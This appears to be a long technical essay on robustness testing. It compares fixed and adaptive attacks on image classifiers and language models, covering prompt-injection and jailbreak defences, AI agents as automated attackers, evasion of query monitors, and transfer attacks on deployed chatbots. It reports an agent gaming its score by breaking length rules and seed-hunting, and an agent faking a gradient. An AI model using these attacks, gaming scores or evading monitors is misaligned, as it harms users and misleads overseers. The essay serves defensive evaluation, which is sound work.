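Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences. But a program can use more than one. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built a tool that searches through combinations of known strategies.

The tool first looks for a version of the model that is easier to attack, by deleting layers or replacing steps that block the gradient. It then tries 64 combinations of attack algorithm, loss and settings on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, tests those on twice as many images, and repeats until one is left. It adds that attack to a list and searches again, using only the images the model still gets right. By default the list has three attacks. The tool uses the altered model only to find candidates and checks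 each one on the real model.

Yao and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack on 24 defences. On 10 of them, the tool fooled the model on an additional 3.0 to 50.8% of images. A selection of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Defence | ε | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the attack found | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top adversarially trained model | 8/255 | 62.80% | 62.79% | 12.7 hours |
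| Input transformations | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% | 1.7 hours |
| Detector of suspicious inputs | 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54% | 4.9 hours |
| The same, with eight attacks | 0.03 | 77.64% | 26.87% | 11.0 hours |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% | 3.0 hours |
| The same, up to 30 seconds per image | 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% | 25.8 hours |

On the detector, the tool with eight attacks did better than the developers' own hand-built attacks, which had left 31.6% accuracy. It didn't always match the experts. For k-winners-take-all at 8/255, Yao and colleagues excluded from the search the type of attack that Tramèr and colleagues had used. The tool found a substitute that left 2.31% accuracy, compared with 0.16% for the original attack.

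The search made its large gains against unusual defences. On five leading RobustBench models, all adversarially trained, it changed AutoAttack's result by less than a tenth of a point, so a team whose model uses only conventional adversarial training has little to gain from this kind of search.

### AI agents as attackers

Yao and colleagues thought that genuinely new attacks could not be fully automated. Carlini and Tramèr, two of the four researchers behind the 2020 study, later helped to build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests how well AI agents can break defences. It contains 51 defences with published research code, plus 24 that Google had rewritten more cleanly as teaching exercises. An agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on them is less than half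 its clean accuracy.

General-purpose coding agents of the time broke none of the defences. The researchers then split the job into four steps: get the model running, make it produce gradients, run FGSM, and extend that to an iterative attack. With these steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running, obtained gradients for 22, made FGSM work on 13 and broke 11. In one failure, an agent supplied a made-up gradient that was just the sum of the pixels.

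Computing costs were low. Model fees ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, and a full run over all 75 defences took 24 to 56 hours on one graphics processor, or about 20 to 45 minutes per defence.

In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, report better results with newer models:

| Attacker | Teaching exercises broken | Research defences broken |
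|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Much of the difficulty with research code was in getting it to run, not in designing attacks. In the first version of the study, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions which that version didn't have. A company testing its own model can give the agent working code, so these percentages probably understate what an agent could do against that model. They are also from mid-2025, and agents have become much more capable since.

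By 2026, AI agents were writing attack algorithms that beat the published ones. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of more than 30 attacks on language models and a fixed computing budget, and asked them to write a better one. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an attack that got harmful requests past an OpenAI safety filter 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best earlier method, on 40 requests that weren't used to develop it. Other attacks the agents developed on unrelated models succeeded 100% of the time against a model trained to resist such attacks, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method.

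The agents made most of their progress by combining and tuning existing attacks, and they did far worse without the library. *Claudini* presents this as a lack of fundamental novelty, which is true, but Tramèr and colleagues also used existing tools to beat all 13 defences. If designing an attack mostly requires recombining known methods, the 2020 conclusion about automation no longer holds, although someone still has to invent those methods.

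An automated attacker needs supervision because it may raise its score without improving its attack. After about 95 attempts, one Claude agent began to use longer attack strings than the rules allowed and to search for lucky random seeds. Tests on unseen requests showed that these tricks hadn't improved the attack. Checking is easier for image classifiers, because a short script can confirm that each altered image is within ε of the original and that the real model misclassifies it, however the agent produced it.

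### Adaptive tests as release gates

Adaptive tests work badly as a release gate, which has to produce results on schedule, at a reasonable cost, and by the same standard for every model. They can take large amounts of computation and expert time, and it is never clear when to stop. The results also depend on who runs the tests, because two testers will rarely build the same attack.

Cost is the weakest of these objections. The attack on k-winners-take-all needed about two million model evaluations per image, which would be expensive on a test set of 10,000. But a team can fail a model without testing the whole set. If the threshold is 45% and the model classifies only 5 of 100 random images correctly under an adaptive attack, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 2% to 11%, so the model clearly fails. Agents can also now make a first attempt for little money.

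The dependence on skill is harder to remove. The developers of the 13 defences had the same published tools as the people who broke them. They also had a reason to want their defences to hold, so an outside tester is preferable. Several testers are better than one. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark for AI agents, three attacking language models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. If several testers attack the same images, the team should combine their results image by image, as AutoAttack does with its four components.

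Finding many successful attacks doesn't show that a tester searched widely. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated tools that hide malicious instructions in the text an AI agent reads. The first found 7,132 working attacks and the second 4,282. The agent followed the attacker in up to 19 of 40 test tasks after retraining on the larger set, compared with 11 after retraining on the smaller one. The researchers think the first tool mostly reworded a few tricks. The test was small, though the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups.

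Repeatability depends partly on keeping records. Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all their attacks, and *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* lets readers look up the log of each agent's attempt at each defence in the 2025 benchmark. Automated searches can also be quite stable. When Yao and colleagues ran theirs three times on the same model, the standard deviation of the result was below 0.2 points.

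Another option is to freeze the attack once it is finished. *APEX* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, optimises each attack against one defence, then replays it unchanged against only that defence. Anyone can repeat the measurement exactly, but the frozen attack stops being adaptive as soon as the developers change the model. Suppose an attack lowers a model's pass rate to 12%, and after the developers patch the model, the same attack lowers it only to 60%. The patch may have fixed the weakness, or it may have moved it slightly, so that an attacker could get back to 12% by adjusting one setting. The developers need a new adaptive attack to tell which happened.

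Old attacks are still useful for catching regressions, meaning weaknesses that an update brings back. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to a matched set of attacks improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, and that Fable 5.1 then lost most of the gain. A team can run saved attacks on every build and keep the adaptive test for major releases or any change to the defence.

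The result also depends on how long the search for an attack runs. In the search by Yao and colleagues, the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all model kept 63.56% accuracy under the default time limit of at most 3 seconds per image, but only 17.70% when the limit was 30 seconds. With a 50% threshold, the model would pass under the shorter limit and fail under the longer one. Using the same time limit for every model makes the rule fair between them, but the team still has to justify the limit it chooses.

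One way to do that is to estimate what an attack would cost a real attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested four leading language models under identical conditions and reported the expected cost of finding a reusable jailbreak. It was $24 in the weakest area of the weakest model, while two models withstood everything the testers tried, up to an estimated $14,000. The accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calculates this cost roughly as the price of one attempt times the number of candidate attacks times the number of attempts spent on each. A cost is easier than a pass rate to compare with an attacker's profit. A fraudster who gains $2,000 from each faked insurance claim would recover $14,000 after seven successes, so that sum wouldn't deter them for long if the attack is reusable.

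For a workable gate, the team would therefore choose the testers and set their access, computing budget and success criterion before the test starts. The model fails if any tester gets its pass rate below the threshold. If none does, the team records what the testers tried and how much computing they used.

### One success outweighs many failures

As with FGSM and PGD, an adaptive attack can disprove a claimed pass rate but can't prove it. An attack that leaves 5 of 100 images correctly classified disproves a claim of 45%, but if an attack fails, another tester may still design one that succeeds.

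Failed attacks do count for something, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let π be the probability, before the test, that a defence has a serious weakness, and *h* the probability that a tester finds such a weakness if it exists. After one failed attempt, the probability of a weakness is

$$\frac{\pi(1-h)}{\pi(1-h) + (1-\pi)} .$$

Take π = 90%, which seems reasonable for a new and unusual defence given the record. A tester who finds 70% of weaknesses and fails to find one here lowers the probability to about 73%. Three such testers, working independently, would lower it to about 20%. If *h* were only 37%, the share of research defences that the best combination of agents broke in 2025, one failed attempt would lower it from 90% to 85%. (Some of those defences may have no weakness large enough to count, so 37% is probably too low for *h*.)

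Few teams know *h* for their testers, but they can estimate it by including models with known weaknesses, without telling the testers, and counting how many they break. Independence is harder to arrange, because three testers who learned from the same papers and start with the same tools will tend to miss the same things. Their three failures to break a model may then provide little more evidence than one.

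## Do language models show the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests?

Language models show the same gap, and it is often wider than in image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

Some of the defences address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's refusals. Others address prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page or email, so that the model acts for the outsider.

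### Why PGD doesn't carry over to text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It converts each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker with the weights can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers. But PGD works by moving a short distance along the gradient, and no token lies a short distance from "invoice". The attacker has to jump to a different token, and the gradient at "invoice" may be a poor guide to the loss there. (Some language models also accept images, and PGD works on those as usual.)

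Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a well-known gradient attack on language models, uses the gradient only to suggest replacement tokens, then tries the candidates on the model. Optimising a 20-token string typically takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that rewrite the text directly, though GCG still succeeded 96% of the time against the one defence they tried it on.

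The perturbation budget has no good equivalent in text. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and someone writing a jailbreak has no original text to stay close to. Testers usually limit the number of attempts instead of the size of the change.

Most static suites for language models are stored lists of prompts that once worked on some model, or fixed templates into which the tester pastes a malicious instruction. AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an AI agent doing office, banking and travel tasks, includes such templates. Developers can train a model to recognise these templates without making it resist the same instruction when it is worded differently.

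### Twelve defences

Three of the 12 defences add instructions to the model's prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate detector to screen the model's inputs or outputs. The last two run a hidden check, such as giving a model a secret task and seeing whether the untrusted text disrupts that task.

Nasr and colleagues used the same loop throughout: propose an attack, score the result, keep the best attempts and revise them. In one version, a language model rewrote earlier attempts while a second model rated them from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries. Another version trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

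The table shows attack success on 80 AgentDojo cases, first under the benchmark's fixed template and then under the search attack. MetaSecAlign, one of the 12 defences, is a model trained to ignore injected instructions.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting (marks off trusted text) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
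| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. A release rule of "at most 1% attack success" on this test would therefore pass the unprotected model, even though the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. The fixed test also can't show whether any of the defences helps this model, because the attack success rate is already zero without them.

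Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models tested with them: Gemini 2.5 Pro, MetaSecAlign and Llama 3.3 70B, which the table leaves out. Nasr and colleagues conclude that these two defences add no robustness. The GPT-5 Mini results fit that conclusion less well, since Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 cases, sampling error alone probably doesn't explain a difference that large, but each figure comes from a single search, and results vary a lot between searches.

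PIGuard did best of the added defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when not under attack from 74% to 39%. A threshold for agents therefore needs a minimum task completion rate, just as one for image classifiers needs a minimum clean accuracy.

When MELON defended Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed template succeeded 23% of the time. A search attack that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge of its design reached 95%. Most of the increase came from repeated tries with feedback, which an attacker can make without knowing that a defence exists.

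Participants in the contest broke every scenario, but a scenario counted as broken if even one person succeeded. On the 29 scenarios used for both the contest and the search attack, the search succeeded in 69%, and the best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. In the MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% of submissions worked on any model.

### Were the attackers too strong?

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. A company estimating its losses also needs to know the effort. The search attack took fairly little, with a median of 13 to 110 queries per successful search, depending on the model and the defence. Training an attacking model takes more computation.

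The feedback that the search attack received is a better reason for caution. When it faced a detector, it received the detector's confidence score and learned whether the detector had flagged the text, but an outsider often gets neither. Real attackers may also lose their accounts before making 100 tries.

The choice of defences also limits the result. Many came from academic papers, although Google sells Model Armor as a product. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack is bound to fail against them in most test scenarios. Those systems suit only some tasks, but leaving them out raises the share of defences that failed.

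### Later studies with smaller gaps

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on two small open models, comparing the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and adaptive attacks reached 50% against some defences that had low static rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose by 11.5 points.

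Part of that rise may come from the choice of test cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40, which He and colleagues picked because a fixed template already worked on them against the undefended model. Even on these easy cases, a search attack modelled on Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded only 57.5% of the time against the undefended model. The selection therefore widens the gap, while the adaptive attacks may have been fairly weak, which would narrow it. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap comes from the selection.

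He and colleagues also found a failure that resembles overfitting to FGSM. They trained a model on injections from an automated attacker that kept repeating two templates. Attacks like those then succeeded less often, but the success rate of a family the model hadn't seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Their own defence rewards the attacker for variety and trains the model to check each action against the user's request. It kept the success rates of all six adaptive attacks below 10%. This result is promising, but the developers ran the test themselves, on 40 cases, and three successes in 40 are consistent with a true rate of nearly 20%.

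*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It tests fixed and adaptive jailbreaks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, on the same model (DeepSeek V4 Flash), with and without Llama Guard 3, a filter that checks for harmful content.

| Attack | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests sent as they are | 25.9% | 2.8% |
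| Stored jailbreak prompts | 25.6% | 8.2% |
| X-Teaming (adaptive) | 50.0% | 39.9% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (adaptive) | 98.0% | 97.9% |

The filter stopped about two-thirds of the stored jailbreaks that had worked without it, a fifth of the successful X-Teaming attacks and almost none of the successful AutoDAN-Turbo attacks. The choice of model mattered more than the filter. Without a defence, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 30.3% of the time on GLM-5.2 and 19.4% on Kimi K3. Static success rates on both models were so close to zero that Le and colleagues left the two models out of the static comparison.

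Stored attacks have become even less informative on leading models. The Italian institute AI4I (2026) red-teamed Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and found that fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after a refusal, usually within one or two rewrites.

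### When the fixed test gives the worse score

An interactive test doesn't always produce more successful attacks. In May 2026, Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker responds to refusals. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that the attack success rate was higher in conversations for Gemini 3 Pro, rising from about 18% to 73%, and for GPT-5.4, rising from a few per cent to nearly 25%. But attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often in conversations. Nova 2 Lite's rate was relatively high for single messages but the lowest of all 15 models in conversations, at about 8%.

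A fixed test can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a model resists multi-turn attacks, and no standard correction would fix this. For the Nova models, the multi-turn conversations missed weaknesses that simpler single-message prompts had found. This doesn't mean the single-message test was too harsh, because each confirmed attack is a real failure of the model, and an attacker can choose to send just one message. A tester should run both attacks and count a request as failed if either succeeds.

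Settings can matter as much as the type of attack. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest multi-turn rate, 88%, with reasoning off and about half that with reasoning on, so passing a test in one mode is no evidence that a model would pass in the other.

Cisco also proposes two release rules. Under the first, a new version would fail if the attack success rate rose by three percentage points on any of the three most effective attack procedures or types of content. This rule needs larger samples than Cisco's own, which had about 2,000 single prompts per model spread over at least ten procedures, an average of 200 or fewer for each. If the true rate stayed at 5% and the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, a procedure with 200 prompts would still show a three-point rise by chance about one time in ten. The second rule would require a manual review if the gap between the two kinds of test exceeded 15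 points, which would flag more than half of the 15 models.

### What developers report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The tests in the table below used different attacks, allowed different numbers of attempts and defined a trial differently, so their results can't be used to rank the models.

| Model and card date (2026) | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
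|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Computer use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | External benchmark | 1 | 0.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | External benchmark | 100 | 4.8% |
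| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, updated August | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per attack | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | External set of stored attacks, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% |

In figures reported by VentureBeat, Opus 4.6's resistance to attack depended heavily on the task. It resisted every attempt in a restricted coding environment, but failed most of the time when it operated a graphical interface and attackers had enough attempts. Safeguards helped, but more than half of the attacks still got through by the 200th attempt.

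Anthropic's adaptive tests use Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan. According to *Gray Swan*, a page of notes on the company's part in testing Mythos Preview, Shade gives the attacker up to 200 attempts to refine an attack. Digital Applied (2026) reports the 0.41% for Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. How robust this makes Fable 5 depends on the denominator. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is very robust. If it is the share of single attempts that worked, and attempts are independent, an attacker who used all 200 would succeed in about 56% of scenarios.

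Attacks in coding also succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than against the older Opus 4.6, where the success rate was 0%. The difference could come from a weaker model, a stronger attack or different scenarios.

Anthropic, a competitor of Google, includes figures for Gemini models in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the card, reports attack success rates of up to 75.6% for these models after 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. That was the worst result among 14 models, but it predates Gemini 4.

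OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both static and adaptive jailbreak tests, run on the model without the extra safeguards that OpenAI uses in production. The static set contains prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that the earlier models' lower scores are therefore expected. For the same reason, the set favors any newer model. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI didn't use in training. In the adaptive test, the attacker changes its approach over a conversation, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

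For prompt injection, OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* stresses that the resulting percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the 0.21% partly measures resistance to a familiar kind of attacker. The external test, which used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, is more informative. Astra's result was 8.5%, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 27.0%. But the test replays stored attacks, so an attacker who adapted to Astra could do better.

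The card's sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection give no score that Astra had to reach before release. Under a limit of 5% attack success, Astra would pass against GPT-Red but fail against Gray Swan's attacks. A usable limit would therefore have to specify the attacker, the task, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place, just as a limit for image classifiers has to specify ε and the attack settings.

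## What changes when the target is a deployed system rather than a model file?

In a test on a model file, the attacker usually has the weights and feeds the altered pixels straight into the network. Outside attackers on a deployed system rarely have either advantage. Their image arrives through an upload form or a camera, software resizes it, and filters or a human reviewer may stop it. Most of these steps make an attack harder, but some create new weaknesses.

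| What stands in the way | Effect on an attack | A test on the file alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights | The attacker needs a substitute model or many queries | Overstates the risk, unless the weights are public or leak |
| Resizing, cropping, compression | Removes or wastes part of the change | Overstates it for attackers who ignore this step, and can understate it if the step itself is weak |
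| Reduced numerical precision | The model in use differs slightly from the one tested | Can err either way |
| Query limits and monitoring | Restricts trial and error | Overstates it while the limits hold |
| Other filters | The attack has to get past all of them | Overstates it, unless one change fools them all |
| Human review | Catches visible changes and doubtful cases | Overstates it where somebody looks |

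Many services round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. The rounded model gives slightly different scores, so an image that only just fooled the original may no longer work, and one that failed may now succeed. Rounding can also leave PGD without useful gradients, so it's safer to compute the attack on the full-precision file and then count the errors it causes on the deployed version.

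### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box method such as PGD on a substitute model and sends the result to the real target. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) describes an adaptive version, in which the target labels the substitute's training data, so the substitute learns to copy the target. The paper tested nine image defences against both kinds of attack, and seven improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network.

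Tests on part of Gmail's malware scanner show how much protection hiding a model's weights gives. A neural network called Magika identifies each attachment's file type and helps route it to the right specialised scanner. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF as another type of file, the PDF can go to a scanner that isn't built to catch it. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested this on 1,130 files. An attacker with the weights could make Magika misidentify a file about 90% of the time by changing 10 bytes. For an attacker who had only one substitute model, a retrained copy of the same design, the rate was 35%. Attacks built on many substitutes at once came close to the rate achieved with the weights. If passing required an attack success rate below 50%, Magika would pass a test using one substitute but fail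 a test using the weights.

Attackers could download the weights of the model Gmail was running, because Google had published the same version of Magika. After this research, Google deployed a defended version. A well-resourced attacker needs to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time.

Fooling Magika wasn't enough to deliver malware, because Gmail also applies rules based on file names. With Gmail's permission, the researchers got around those rules and sent one malicious PDF to their own account. The file arrived without its extension, which would have made it hard to open on some computers. This single delivery shows that an attack could get through the whole system, but not how often it would succeed.

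### Attacks by repeated queries

An attacker who can query the deployed system repeatedly can search it directly for inputs that make it fail. Score-based attacks, such as Square Attack, need the model's output scores, while label-only attacks need only the final answer, which is all that many products reveal.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, analyse a family of label-only attacks that search for a good pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each input value. The attacker scales the pattern up until the label changes, then uses binary search to find the smallest size that works. Eight queries are enough to find that size to within 1/256 of the starting range. The attacker then flips the signs in one half of the image, keeps the flip if a smaller change now works, and repeats this for the other half, then for quarters,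 eighths and so on. The first five rounds test 62 blocks, each of which takes at least one query. Liu and colleagues show that, with enough queries, this search approaches the pattern FGSM would use, although the attacker never sees a gradient.

Query counts vary widely between attacks. Liu and colleagues treat fewer than 100 queries per image as a low budget. Sign-OPT, an older label-only attack, typically samples 200 directions per step, so 50 steps take at least 10,000 queries. AutoAttack's version of Square Attack uses up to 5,000 queries.

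A limit on queries per account can therefore stop many of these attacks, unless the attacker opens more accounts. Some services could also monitor the queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes systems that store past queries and reject a new query, or ban the account, if it is too similar to a stored one. One such monitor, Blacklight, cut the success rate of leading query attacks to as little as 0%.

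Those attacks took no account of the monitor. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) describes an adaptive attack that first works out how the monitor behaves and then spaces its queries to avoid rejection. It raised the success rate against recent monitors from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. Blacklight also detected none of the attacks by Liu and colleagues.

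Monitoring can hurt ordinary customers too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that similarity-based monitors may flag harmless queries that resemble one another, such as stills from a security camera. Loosening the similarity limit would reduce these false alarms but make it easier for attackers to avoid detection.

### Resizing and compression

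An attacker who doesn't know how a system preprocesses images wastes much of their effort. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini measured this in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2022), using label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier. The best untargeted attack needed an average L2 change of 3.6 on the model alone. When the system first shrank images from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by keeping some pixels and dropping the rest, the same attack needed an average change of 16.5.

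The system keeps about one pixel in 21, so an attack that spreads its change evenly puts most of it on pixels that never reach the model. L2 size grows with the square root of the number of changed pixels, so it should increase by a factor of about 4.6, the square root of 21. The increase from 3.6 to 16.5 matches this almost exactly.

This protection disappears once the attacker identifies the resizing step, which often takes only a few hundred queries and doesn't have to be repeated for later images. The attacker can then design the attack on the small image and calculate which pixels to change in the large one. Attacks that used this knowledge were about as effective as attacks on the bare model.

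Image compression can also appear to protect a model. *MissClick* (2026), a study of models that find buttons on a computer screen, reports that JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the success rate of untargeted attacks on one model from 75% to below 21%. The attack wasn't designed to account for either step, and the paper warns that the result doesn't establish robustness against one that is. Compression also lowered that model's clean accuracy from 84.2% to 79.3%.

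Resizing can add a weakness. An attacker can make a large image that looks like one thing to a person but becomes a picture of something else when the software shrinks it. The classifier labels the small picture correctly, so no test on the model file would reveal the weakness. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* finds that most defences against such images fail when the attacker targets the resizing step and the model together.

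### Altered images that misled leading chatbots

Transfer attacks also work on some of the best-known AI products. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on public image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into numbers describing its content. They altered pictures so that the encoders represented them as showing a different subject, then gave the pictures to commercial models whose weights they had never seen. A person still saw the original subject, often with some visible noise, but the models answered normally about the wrong subject. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because the request looks harmless to the model.

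The main tests used a budget of 8/255:

| Test | Altered images | Model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong person chosen by the attacker | 90 | Grok 4.2 | 54.4% |
| | 90 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% |
| | 90 | Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% |
| | 90 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% |
| Agrees to edit an explicit picture | Two sets of 50 | Grok-Imagine-Image-Pro | 100% and 84% |
| | Two sets of 50 | GPT 5.4 Image 2 | 96% and 92% |
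| | Two sets of 50 | Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 94% and 70% |
| Calls a real historical photograph fake | 8, five tries each | Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
| | 8, five tries each | Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| | 8, five tries each | GPT-5.4 | 67.5% |
| | 8, five tries each | Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| | 8, five tries each | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| | 8, five tries each | Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

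The paper's headline figure, 22–100% across six models, comes from the first two tests, although their tables name seven models. Neither test includes Claude, and GPT-5.4 is missing from the first because, like Claude, it refuses to identify people. Hiding a person's identity is much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. The four models in the first test failed to name the right person in 84–96% of cases.

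Two further tests used 100 altered images each. Gemini's image model accepted 86% of requests to edit pictures of public figures, and Grok's accepted 81% of requests for sexualised edits of women. Both models had refused all of these requests when the pictures were unaltered.

Five of the six models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also gave wrong medical advice when shown an altered photograph of an acne drug that can cause birth defects. They described the drug as safe in pregnancy on each of five tries. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it. This attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255 because models can often read the text on a package.

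Zhang and colleagues call their success rates strict lower bounds, because a real attacker can try several variants in private and publish only one that works. Even at Gemini's 22.2%, an attacker with five independent variants would have a better than 70% chance that at least one works. They also used a basic attack, so a better one could succeed more often.

That argument applies to attackers who can choose their material, not to every picture a user might upload. Zhang and colleagues picked suitable images by hand for their case studies. The Wilson interval for Gemini's 22.2% runs from about 15% to 32%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the 90 images come from only ten photographs. At a budget of 4/255, the attack almost never made a model name a chosen person.

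The explicit pictures also got past two separate commercial nudity detectors, which flagged all ten originals but none of the 100 altered versions. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% if the same images fooled both. A team therefore has to test its filters together.

### Weaker results in the field

Older tests on cloud services found much lower rates. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tried 180 combinations of substitute model and attack on the vision services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They altered 200 photographs to produce 36,000 images for each of two tasks. In object recognition, the average misclassification rate was about 6% for Alibaba, 7% for Amazon, 19% for Baidu and 23% for Google. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these rates because they had to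 match each service's labels to their own by hand.

These averages describe an attacker who picks a method at random, and they include many weak methods. Zhang and colleagues used one method that earlier research had shown to transfer well, so the two studies don't conflict. On remote targets, FGSM's misclassification rate was about 7 points higher than PGD's, probably because PGD's extra steps fit details of the substitute that the target doesn't share. A team that drops FGSM because PGD is stronger on the model file could miss the better transfer attack.

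Physical attacks have had mixed success. A sticker on a road sign can turn a black area white, which changes those pixels by up to 255 brightness levels. That change is far outside a budget of 8/255, so a high PGD pass rate doesn't measure resistance to it. But the sticker covers only a small area, and it has to work at many distances and angles and in changing light. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving.

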